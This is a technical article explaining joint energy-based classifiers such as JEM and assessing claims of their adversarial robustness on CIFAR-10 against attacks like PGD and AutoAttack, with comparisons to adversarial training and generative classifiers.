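# Adversarial Robustness Claims for Joint Energy-Based Classifiers

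## How a classifier can be read as an energy-based model, and how robustness is measured

A joint energy-based classifier is an image classifier whose outputs give the probability of each label for an image, as in any classifier, and also score how probable the image itself is. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, introduced the first widely cited version, JEM (joint energy-based model). They reported that JEM withstood many adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, even though it had not been trained on any. A classifier that became robust just by learning what images look like would have been a considerable advance, because the usual defence, adversarial training, has to generate adversarial examples throughout training and tends to lower accuracy on unaltered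 images. Later tests found a much smaller gain. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, describe the robustness of joint energy-based models as far inferior to that of adversarial training.

### From logits to an energy

A classifier for K classes is a function f, with adjustable weights θ, that turns an image x into K real numbers, one per label. These numbers are the logits, and f(x)[y] stands for the logit of label y. Most experiments on JEM use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image there has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so x consists of 3,072 numbers and f(x) of ten. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

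p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)[y′])

An energy-based model defines probabilities in much the same way, but over images. Take any function E that gives each image a single number, its energy. Then

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

is a probability density, provided Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible images. Low energy means high probability. For images nobody can compute Z, since the integral runs over thousands of dimensions, so in practice the model yields the ratio of two images' probabilities and never the probabilities themselves.

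Grathwohl and colleagues connected the two by treating each logit as the negative energy of an image together with a label, E(x,y) = −f(x)[y]. The joint density is then

p(x,y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

where Z now sums over labels as well as integrating over images. Adding up the joint density over all labels gives the density of the image alone:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Set beside the general form above, this fixes the marginal energy, the energy of an image regardless of label:

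E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]) = −LogSumExp f(x)

Dividing p(x,y) by p(x) gives the probability of the label given the image. Z appears in both and cancels, leaving the ordinary softmax. Reading the network as an energy-based model therefore doesn't change its classifications.

The energy-based reading uses the overall level of the logits, which classification ignores. Suppose a network with three classes outputs the logits 2, 1 and 0 for an image. The softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the marginal energy is −2.41. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the label probabilities unchanged, because exp(5) multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the softmax, but the energy falls to −7.41 and the image's unnormalised probability rises about 148-fold. Adding the same constant for every image would not change p(x), because Z would increase by the same factor. Ordinary training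 rewards only correct label probabilities, so it does not directly constrain how the overall level of the logits varies between images. Any classifier has a p(x) in this sense, but without further training there is no reason to expect it to describe real images.

### Training on labels and images together

JEM's training maximises the joint likelihood of images and labels, which splits into two terms:

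log p(x,y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The first term, log p(y|x), is the standard classifier training objective. Its negative is the cross-entropy loss, which in terms of energies equals E(x,y) − E(x). The second term, log p(x), trains the network to give real images high probability. Other splits are possible in theory. Grathwohl and colleagues tried log p(x|y) + log p(y), and accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 92.9% to 30.1%. They preferred log p(y|x) + log p(x) because training on p(x) requires an approximation, and this split keeps it out of the term that trains the network to classify.

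The difficulty with log p(x) is Z. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, a change in the weights affects both parts, and the derivative of log Z works out as minus the average of ∂E/∂θ over images drawn from the model's own distribution. Hence

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = (average of ∂E(x′)/∂θ over model samples x′) − ∂E(x)/∂θ

A step along this gradient lowers the energy of the real image and raises the energy of the samples. Both parts of the step are necessary, because lowering all energies equally would leave the probabilities unchanged. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the two parts cancel once the model's distribution matches the data, so learning stops.

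To get the samples x′, Grathwohl and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts from some image, often pure noise, and repeatedly moves a little way towards lower energy while adding random noise:

x_new = x − (α/2) ∂E(x)/∂x + ε

where α is the step size and ε is Gaussian noise with variance α. If the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule and the number of steps grows without limit, the resulting images are true samples from p(x). JEM's procedure meets neither condition. It takes a few steps of constant size, with α = 2, for which the formula prescribes noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4; the noise that JEM actually adds has a standard deviation of 0.01, some 140 times less. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that this is no longer a valid sampler, and explain that at useful step sizes the prescribed noise would drown the gradient. Yang and Ji (2021),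 in *JEM++*, found the noise so unimportant that they analysed SGLD as plain gradient descent on the energy. JEM's "samples" are thus better thought of as images at the end of a short slide downhill, and its training as only a rough version of maximum likelihood.

The same procedure can start from a test image, and running a few SGLD steps on it before classifying is called Langevin refinement. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes this as a natural refinement mechanism, since the steps tend to move any input towards regions that the model scores as more probable. JEM-0, JEM-1 and JEM-10 are the same trained network with 0, 1 or 10 such steps.

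Sampling accounts for most of the computation in training, because each SGLD step takes about as much as one training iteration of a normal classifier. When every chain of steps started from fresh noise, Grathwohl and colleagues needed at least 80 steps per iteration for reasonably stable training. They reduced this to 20 with a replay buffer, which stores earlier samples and supplies the starting points for most new chains. An image therefore accumulates many more steps over the course of training than it receives in any one iteration. JEM takes the buffer from *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019), which started 95% of chains from the buffer and the rest from uniform noise.

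One iteration of JEM's training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and compute the cross-entropy loss on the labels.
2. Pick starting points for the samples: with probability 95% an image from the buffer, which holds 10,000, and with probability 5% fresh uniform noise.
3. Run 20 SGLD steps from each starting point, moving along the gradient of LogSumExp f(x) with a multiplier of 1 and adding noise with standard deviation 0.01.
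4. Compute the generative loss, which is the energy of the real images minus the energy of the samples.
5. Add the two losses and adjust the weights to reduce the sum.
6. Return the new samples to the buffer.

The fourth step differs from the pseudocode in the original appendix, which has the wrong sign for a loss to be minimised and would raise the energy of real images if followed literally. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (Knopov, 2026) gives the correct sign and reports a replication whose settings Knopov checked against the official code. With 40 SGLD steps per iteration from the start, the replication reached 92.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the original. Its generated images scored somewhat worse, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better) of 44.5 against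 the original's 38.4. All four of Knopov's training runs, two with SGLD and two with a modified sampler, collapsed between epochs 115 and 132, which is consistent with the instability that Grathwohl and colleagues reported.

The network is a WideResNet-28-10, a common residual network with 28 layers and ten times the standard width. It is trained for 150 epochs (passes through the data) with the Adam optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.0001 that is multiplied by 0.3 after epochs 50 and 100. Grathwohl and colleagues scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1 and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.03 to the training images. They also removed batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics of the whole batch, because it would make an image's energy depend on the other images in the batch. This alone raised the plain classifier's error from 4.2% to 6.4%. Learning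 p(x) as well brings the error to 7.1% for JEM, so most of the accuracy gap between JEM and a normal WideResNet comes from removing batch normalisation.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and pixel scales

For an image x that a classifier correctly labels c, an adversarial example is another valid image z, within a distance ε of x, that the classifier labels differently. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Two common distance measures are L∞ and L2. Under L∞, each colour value may change by at most ε, and all of them may change at once. L2 limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the summed squares of the changes in colour values, so the attacker may spread the change across the image or concentrate it in a few pixels.

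For CIFAR-10, the usual budgets are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) adopted both for *RobustBench*, their public leaderboard of robust classifiers, reasoning that changes of this size should never alter an image's true label. Each budget allows changes that the other rules out. An L∞ attack that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit, while an L2 attack can shift a single colour value by 0.5, half its range. Robustness under one measure is therefore weak evidence of robustness under the other.

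Papers express perturbation budgets on different pixel scales, which makes their numbers easy to misread. JEM's network takes inputs between −1 and 1, so every distance is twice what it would be on a scale from 0 to 1. Du and Mordatch give budgets in brightness levels from 0 to 255.

| Budget | In levels, 0 to 255 | Pixels from 0 to 1 | Pixels from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, half the usual | 4 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
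| L∞, usual for CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| L2, usual for CIFAR-10 | 127.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A budget of 0.031 is therefore the usual budget on one scale and half the usual budget on another. L2 figures can also be calculated differently. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) divide by the number of pixels, so their L2 budgets are as small as 0.005.

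Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and report the share of images still classified correctly as robust accuracy. This figure is an upper bound on the true value, because a weak attack can miss errors that a stronger one would find. It therefore means little unless the attack and the budget are stated. Certification methods give lower bounds, but these are often far below the true value.

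### PGD and AutoAttack

Evaluations normally assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture, its weights and how any defence works, and can therefore compute gradients. If the defence is randomised, the attacker knows the distribution of the random draws but not their outcome. A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's outputs and has to use gradient-free methods such as random search.

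Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack. It starts at the image or at a random point nearby, takes a step in the direction that most increases the loss on the true label, and, if the step has left the permitted region, moves back to the closest point inside it. Then it repeats:

x_new = P(x + η ∇L(x))

Here L is the loss (usually cross-entropy), η is the step size, and P is the projection back into the budget. For L∞ attacks, the step uses only the sign of each gradient component.

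PGD can fail without any visible sign. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network is almost certain of the right label, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Multiplying all logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any classification. In one published defence they examined, accuracy was 81.3% on clean images and 79.7% under cross-entropy attacks, but their full set of attacks cut it to 40.2%. An evaluation that depends on the scale of the logits deserves some suspicion for a model like JEM, whose training deliberately shapes their level.

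Their remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings, so that evaluators have nothing to tune and nothing to tune badly:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD begins with a large step of twice the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
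- Auto-PGD on the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, which compares the true label's logit with a rival's and divides by a gap between the larger logits. Neither shifting nor rescaling the logits affects it. The attack aims in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong labels, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.
- The targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
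- Square Attack, a random search that uses the classifier's output scores and no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks in the ensemble fail on it. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic models from published defence papers and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. They also tested randomised defences, including JEM's three variants, and found lower robust accuracy than reported for every one. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the standard tool, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses the same four attacks. Because AutoAttack's settings are fixed, evaluators should also test an unusual defence with an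 adaptive attack designed specifically for it.

### Adversarial training and gradient masking

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ within ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

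The inner maximisation searches for an adversarial example, in practice by running a few steps of PGD on each image in the batch. The outer minimisation then trains the network to label those altered images correctly. Because this method prepares a network for one kind of perturbation, it gives limited protection against other kinds. This limitation matters when comparing it with JEM, which does not train against any specific attack.

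Many other defences obstruct the attack without making the classifier more robust. This is called gradient masking, because adversarial examples still exist but the gradients do not lead to them. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six completely and one partially. Adversarial training was one of the two exceptions, and still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at an L∞ perturbation limit of 0.031.

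They distinguish three causes. A defence may contain operations that have no usable derivative. It may be random, so that the gradient from a single run misrepresents its average behaviour; attackers can average over many runs instead, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Or it may pass the image through so many successive computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Langevin refinement is exposed to the last two because it adds noise and chains several gradient steps before the network classifies the image.

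Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that an evaluation has run into masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail to reach 100% success. An attacker free to change the image completely should always win.
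- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, turns up adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not bring the attacker more success.

The absence of these signs does not prove that a defence is sound, though researchers soon began to treat it as proof. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that it cannot serve as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that inject noise. The presence of a sign is more informative. For one model on the RobustBench leaderboard, Square Attack found far more adversarial examples than the white-box attacks had, and robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack was 18.5%, against the 52.4% in the original paper. The discrepancy prompted Croce and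 colleagues to rerun Square Attack with 30 random restarts, which lowered the figure further, to 7.4%.

RobustBench does not rank classifiers that have random components or that run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard attack has proved reliable against either type. Langevin refinement has both features, so testing it requires an attack designed for it.

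## Why joint training was expected to resist attacks

Grathwohl and colleagues gave three reasons to hope that a classifier trained to model p(x) would withstand attacks it had not been trained against. First, adversarial examples should be improbable under a good model of images. Second, training with SGLD resembles adversarial training. Third, adversarial training resembles score matching, another way of fitting an energy-based model. They offered these reasons as motivation for experiments and did not prove a bound on robustness.

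### Adversarial examples as improbable images

An attacked image can be within a few brightness levels of a real photograph and still lie in a region with almost no training data, so a classifier's errors there are unsurprising. An accurate p(x) would be low at such a point. The defender could then reject the image, or use Langevin refinement to move it to a more probable image nearby and classify that instead. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) call the premise the "off-manifold" conjecture, meaning that the images of each class occupy a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all pixel values, and adversarial examples lie off it. They acknowledge a challenge from Gilmer and colleagues, who had trained networks to tell two concentric spheres apart and then fooled them while keeping every attacked point on its sphere.

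Even if the conjecture holds, the defence needs a good estimate of p(x). Grathwohl and colleagues tested JEM's estimate on an easier task, separating CIFAR-10 photographs from images in other datasets. They report the probability that a CIFAR-10 image scores higher than an outside image, so random guessing would give 0.5. Using log p(x) as the score, JEM reached 0.67 against photographs of house numbers, 0.67 against CIFAR-100 and 0.75 against celebrity faces. An ordinary WideResNet, using its confidence in its top label as the score, reached 0.93, 0.85 and 0.62. JEM's density therefore helps identify unusual images, but the ordinary classifier's confidence worked better on two of these three datasets.

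An attacker can also target the density itself, since it is the output of a neural network. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) found small perturbations that distorted the likelihood scores of Glow and RealNVP, two models that compute exact likelihoods. According to *Generative Robust Classification* (2022), a robust density model must assign low likelihood to adversarial as well as ordinary outliers, which the models available at the time could not do.

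JEM-0, the version of JEM that classifies without refinement, neither rejects improbable images nor repairs them, because p(x) cancels out of its label probabilities. The density argument can justify refinement, but any robustness in JEM-0 has to come indirectly, from how training on p(x) changes the weights that produce the logits.

Nor does p(x) reveal every change of label. Take a classifier with two classes and an image with logits (5, 3), which it assigns to the first class with probability 0.88. Suppose an attack changes the logits to (3, 5). The classifier now prefers the second class, again with probability 0.88, but the marginal energy is the same in both cases:

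−log(exp(5) + exp(3)) = −5.127

No test based on p(x) alone can detect that swap. An attack could even raise p(x). If it leaves the first logit at 5 and raises the second to 6, the label changes, the energy falls to −6.313, and p(x) rises to about 3.3 times its original value. The definition of the energy does not prevent this, but whether an attacker can reach such logits within the budget depends on the trained network.

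Defences that repaired an image before classifying it had also done poorly. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, reviewed several that projected inputs onto a learned manifold and then classified the result, all of which had proved ineffective. They gave two reasons: many adversarial examples still look like normal data, and the classifier that receives the projected image is as vulnerable as before. The second reason fits a later defence, DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to denoise images. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, cut DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.29% to 44.53% at the usual L∞ budget. The purified images still showed the right class, but enough of the perturbation remained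 to mislead the classifier.

### Likelihood training beside adversarial training

Both JEM and adversarial training use gradients to construct inputs that produce a particular response in the network, then adjust the weights to weaken that response. Grathwohl and colleagues also pointed out that adversarially trained classifiers can generate convincing images by repeatedly refining them, much as SGLD does, which made a common mechanism plausible.

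Yang and Ji gave the resemblance a mathematical form. In the log-likelihood of a real image x_r, −E(x_r) − log Z, the term log Z behaves like a smoothed maximum of −E(x) over all images. Replacing it with the maximum itself, which is minus the lowest energy of any image, turns likelihood training into

max over θ of [ min over x of E(x) − E(x_r) ]

Yang and Ji reached this expression by treating the noiseless sampler as a search for the lowest-energy image. The expression is approximate because true likelihood training averages over samples, and because a few gradient steps may not find the minimum. Adversarial training chooses θ to minimise the average worst-case loss within ε of each training image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents this as a robust optimisation problem.

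JEM training and adversarial training both search over inputs in an inner loop, then adjust the weights in the opposite direction in an outer loop. They are similar enough that Yang and Ji could speed up JEM with a technique designed for adversarial training. However, the two searches cover different images and optimize for different outcomes.

| | Likelihood term in JEM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
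| Search starts from | Noise or a stored sample | A labelled training image, or a point near it |
| Distance limit | None around a labelled image | ε around that image |
| Search tries to | Lower the marginal energy | Raise the loss on the true label |
| Weight update | Raises the sample's energy and lowers a real image's | Makes the true label more probable at the altered image |

On JEM's pixel scale, from −1 to 1, the usual L2 budget for an attack is 1.0, while uniform noise is typically about 32 units from a uniformly mid-grey image and further from any other. Samples in the replay buffer have moved a long way from their noisy starting points, but no rule keeps them near a training image. Yang and Ji's version limits each step only relative to the sample's previous position, so a sample can still end up anywhere after many steps.

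The likelihood term also does not use the true label. If training could adjust the logits directly, raising the energy of a sample with logits (5, 3) would lower both, in proportion to their probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The network would become less confident there, whichever label is right. If the same logits belonged to an attacked image whose true label was the second, raising the energy would not correct the mistake, but adversarial training would, because it lowers the first logit and raises the second, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.88.

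Grathwohl and colleagues also tried a sampler that used labels. It picked a label at random, followed the gradient of that label's logit, and then discarded the label. The samples looked better to people, but the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.2%, compared with 92.9% when trained with the sampler they adopted. This sampler still did not search around a labelled image for inputs the classifier would get wrong.

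JEM's objective does not directly control the predicted label inside the small ball around a training image. The cross-entropy term acts at the training image itself, with a little Gaussian noise added, and the likelihood term acts at that image and at samples elsewhere. Joint training could still make the label more stable by encouraging smoother features throughout the network, but that would be a side effect, and only attacks can show how large it is.

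### Score matching and input gradients

Score matching is linked to robustness through how sharply a network responds to small changes in its input. For a tiny perturbation δ, the loss rises by roughly the dot product of δ and the loss gradient ∇L(x). If the L2 norm of δ is at most ε, the largest such rise is ε times the L2 norm of the gradient. Penalising large input gradients therefore approximates adversarial training when ε is small, and Grathwohl and colleagues cite earlier work by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues for this connection.

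Score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, fits a model by matching the gradient of its log-density to that of the data. This avoids Z, which does not depend on x and so has no gradient with respect to the image. In practice it minimises the following quantity, averaged over real images:

½ ‖∇ log p(x)‖² + Σ_i ∂² log p(x) / ∂x_i²

The first term penalises steep changes in log-density at real images, and the second favours peaks over valleys there. Since ∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x), the first term penalises an input gradient, as the approximation to adversarial training does.

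However, the penalty applies to the gradient of the marginal energy E(x), not to that of the classification loss. The loss equals E(x,y) − E(x), so its gradient can be large even where E(x) is flat. For example, at logits (5, 3), a perturbation that lowers the first logit by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.074 narrows the first label's lead but leaves E(x) unchanged to first order, so the penalty does not discourage sensitivity to it.

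Grathwohl and colleagues trained JEM with SGLD, not score matching. They mentioned score matching as a direction for further research, observing that its recent success on large images had required a network that outputs the gradient of the log-density rather than the density itself. The argument from score matching is therefore an analogy between related methods, and it is the weakest of the three arguments as a prediction about JEM.

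### The record of generative classifiers

Researchers had already begun testing the density argument on generative classifiers. These learn p(x|y), the probability of an image given each label, and use Bayes' rule to find the most probable label for the image. Unlike JEM, they usually have no separate training term for p(y|x).

Early results on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits, were encouraging. Schott and colleagues trained one variational autoencoder, a generative model that builds images from a short code, for each digit. To classify an image, their method searched each autoencoder's codes for the best reconstruction and compared the resulting likelihoods. At an L2 budget of 1.5, it had 80% robust accuracy, against 35% for a network adversarially trained under L∞. When the attacker could change any 12 pixels, it had 78% and the adversarially trained network had 0%.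 But at an L∞ budget of 0.3, its robust accuracy was only 8%, against 88% for adversarial training. A variant that first rounded every pixel to black or white reached 77%, but rounding alone gave an ordinary network 64%. Schott and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the L2 perturbation needed to fool the method, averaging 0.69 across the test set, so the evidence for its robustness did not come only from failed attacks. On CIFAR-10, a preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on clean images.

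Li and colleagues went further with natural photographs. Their fully generative models classified fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so they tested those models on telling airplanes from frogs and built a ten-class version that used features from VGG16, a standard pretrained classifier. On the two-class task, the best model kept 83.9% accuracy under PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.05. Black-box attacks were less successful than white-box ones, and they concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the results.

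Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke the ten-class and MNIST models with a stronger attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They found that only one of the four terms in each label's score varied much between labels, so they aimed PGD at that term alone and used more random samples to reduce noise. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues had also proposed a detector to reject suspicious inputs. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues evaded the classifier and detector together every time by making an image's VGG16 features match those of an image from another class. They left open whether similar attacks would break the method of Schott and colleagues.

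Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) questioned the density argument itself in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. Jacobsen and Grathwohl, another co-author, also worked on JEM. The paper constructs a case in which a generative classifier matches the data almost perfectly, yet an attacker can fool it on nearly half of all inputs without lowering their likelihood.

The construction has two classes of points in a space of high dimension d. Almost all of class 0 lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1 + Δ, with a small fraction λ₁ inside the unit ball. Class 1 lies mostly between radii 2 and 3, with a much smaller fraction λ₂ inside the unit ball. A point in the unit ball therefore almost certainly belongs to class 0. The model matches class 1 exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball of radius 1 + Δ. This is a tiny error by the usual measures, because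 nearly all of the larger ball's volume is in its outer shell. The unit ball makes up only (1 + Δ)^−d of that volume, which is about 10^−127 for Δ = 0.1 and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Provided λ₂ is much larger than this fraction, the model assigns the unit ball to class 1. An attacker can then change the label of almost any class 0 point by moving it inwards by at most Δ, which also raises its likelihood under the model.

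This rules out a general guarantee, though natural images need not have such a geometry. A second argument by Fetaya and colleagues applies more directly to photographs. Knowing which of ten labels is correct saves at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, when encoding an image that takes around 10,000 bits, so a model trained for likelihood gains little from getting the label right. JEM's separate cross-entropy term addresses that problem, but wrong labels remain difficult to detect from the likelihood. A logit lead of about 14 makes a label 99.999% certain, whereas the log-likelihoods of images run into the thousands and vary by far more than 14, so an image paired with the wrong label need not stand out as improbable.

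Fetaya and colleagues tested versions of Glow that rejected images below a likelihood threshold. On CIFAR-10, a gradient attack aimed at both the classifier and the threshold succeeded on at most 6% of images. The boundary attack, which uses no gradients and starts from a real image of another class, succeeded on all of them at an L2 budget of 0.13, about a quarter of the usual one. It never succeeded on MNIST. Tests that blended pairs of images from different classes suggested a reason. Blended digits were much less probable under the model than real ones, but blended photographs were on average slightly more probable than real photographs, and none fell below the threshold. The attack could therefore move from one class to another without passing through improbable images. Digits pasted onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds behaved like photographs in the blending test, although the model still classified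 98% of them correctly. Fetaya and colleagues concluded that the problem was the amount of image detail unrelated to the label.

Grathwohl and colleagues blamed the failure to scale beyond MNIST on a lack of powerful enough generative models, and hoped JEM would help. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) tested that explanation. Its classifier reached 95.04% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with highly competitive likelihoods, and it correctly rated blended photographs as less probable than real ones. PGD still fooled it on all 216 test images, at the usual budget in both L∞ and L2. The better density fixed the fault that Fetaya and colleagues had identified, but it did not make the classifier robust. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that MNIST may be special because Euclidean distance is a meaningful measure of similarity for digits but a poor one for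 photographs.

The most favourable later result came from Chen and colleagues, who turned a diffusion model into a classifier. The classifier adds noise to an image at many levels and picks the label that best helps the network predict the noise. On 512 CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack, it kept 35.94% robust accuracy in L∞ and 76.95% in L2 at the usual perturbation budgets, without adversarial training. Adding five gradient steps towards higher p(x) before classification, which is similar to Langevin refinement, raised these to 75.67% and 82.03%. They also calculated that an optimal diffusion classifier would be 100% robust, but they defined optimal as having the lowest possible loss on the test images as well as the training images, which means the model has in effect memorised the answers.

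The contrast with the complete failure in 2021 is hard to attribute to density alone, since both classifiers use closely related generative models. Chen and colleagues found that using fewer noise levels barely affected clean accuracy but greatly reduced robust accuracy. This suggests that much of the robustness comes from averaging over noise, which JEM does not do. Chen and colleagues' highest figures also depend on an attack that approximates the gradient through the five repair steps. They could compute the exact gradient for only one step, where the two attacks gave almost the same result, 69.53% and 69.92%.

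By 2026 generative classifiers had not replaced adversarial training. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival method for purifying images, reports that classifying with Chen and colleagues' full method takes several hundred times as much computation as classifying with ADBM. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-evaluation that found the robustness gains from diffusion models had been overestimated, and notes that how such tests should handle randomness is still debated. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive models on RobustBench rely on adversarial training, although the leaderboard leaves out some generative methods because it excludes randomised defences and those that optimise each input.

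## The original attacks on the classifier without refinement

These arguments don't predict how much robustness joint training should add, so the case for JEM depends on how it performs under attack. Grathwohl and colleagues attacked versions of JEM on CIFAR-10 that used 0, 1 and 10 steps of Langevin refinement. The version with no refinement steps, JEM-0, is the clearest test of joint training itself because it adds no randomness and lets an attacker use ordinary gradients.

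### The attack procedure

The main attack was white-box PGD with 40 iterations and 20 random restarts, from Foolbox, a public library of attacks. For each image, Grathwohl and colleagues used a binary search to find the smallest perturbation budget ε at which PGD could change the label, rather than fixing a budget in advance. If PGD succeeds at 8 brightness levels, for example, the search tests 4 next, and if PGD fails there, it tests 6. An image whose smallest successful budget is 5 counts as correctly classified at 4 and misclassified at 8, so one round of searches gives robust accuracy at every budget. The paper presents the results as curves for L∞ and L2, with budgets in brightness levels on a 0 to 255 scale.

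The search also scales PGD's step size in proportion to the budget ε, according to *Gradient-based attacks*, a page of Foolbox's documentation. By default the step is ε/30, so under L∞ 40 steps can move a colour value by at most 1.33ε. A random start near one edge of the permitted range can be almost 2ε from the opposite edge, too far to reach in 40 steps, which is one reason to restart many times. Grathwohl and colleagues do not give their step size, but their 40 iterations match Foolbox's default for PGD.

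If PGD misses an adversarial example that exists at 6 levels, the search moves on to larger budgets and records too large a distance for that image, which raises the curve. Running more iterations does not reliably fix this. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, and that the best step size differs between classifiers. Across 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.0% with an adaptive step. But results for individual networks varied widely with the step size, so the small average difference is weak evidence about JEM.

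Grathwohl and colleagues also ran two gradient-free attacks. The boundary attack starts from an image that the classifier labels differently from the original and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. Foolbox's random starting points often failed on JEM, so Grathwohl and colleagues started from a correctly classified image of another class, which they chose using the model's top two predictions. The pointwise attack also starts from a misclassified image and, according to Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, runs a separate binary search for each input dimension between that image and the original. Schott and colleagues designed it to change as few pixels as possible, but L∞ and L2 budgets don't limit the number of changed pixels.

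PGD was more successful than either gradient-free attack, and Grathwohl and colleagues concluded that JEM was not "cheating" through vanishing gradients. They were mainly concerned about gradients through the refinement steps, which JEM-0 does not have. For JEM-0, the comparison rules out only severe gradient masking, where an attacker does better by ignoring the gradients. It does not show that PGD came close to the smallest possible perturbation, because the two gradient-free attacks may have been weak too.

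### The rival classifiers

The attacks were expensive, so Grathwohl and colleagues drew 300 test images at random and used the same 300 for every model. They compared JEM with:

- a standard classifier, trained only on labels;
- adversarial training under the norm of the attack, using the method of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* for L∞ and a ResNet that Santurkar and colleagues had trained with a budget of 0.5 for L2;
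- a method by Salman and colleagues that combines adversarial training with randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer, which makes it possible to certify that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label.

Grathwohl and colleagues pointed out that they attacked each competing robust model in the norm it was trained for, but attacked a single JEM network in both L2 and L∞. They cited earlier evidence that a network adversarially trained under L∞ loses considerable robustness under L2 attacks.

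However, they did not show how the rivals performed in the other norm. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, later tested this on a public network adversarially trained under L2. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the network kept 29.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. JEM-0's original curve shows about 20% at the same budget, under a weaker attack. In this case, adversarial training under L2 gave more protection against L∞ attacks than joint training did.

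### Results for JEM-0

JEM-0, which had 92.9% accuracy on clean images, was more robust than the standard classifier in both norms. It was also more robust under the gradient-free attacks. Grathwohl and colleagues concluded that "simply adding EBM [energy-based model] training can produce more robust models". They did not claim that JEM was more robust than adversarial training, which did better at many budgets. Their stronger claim, that JEM could match specialised defences, depended on refinement.

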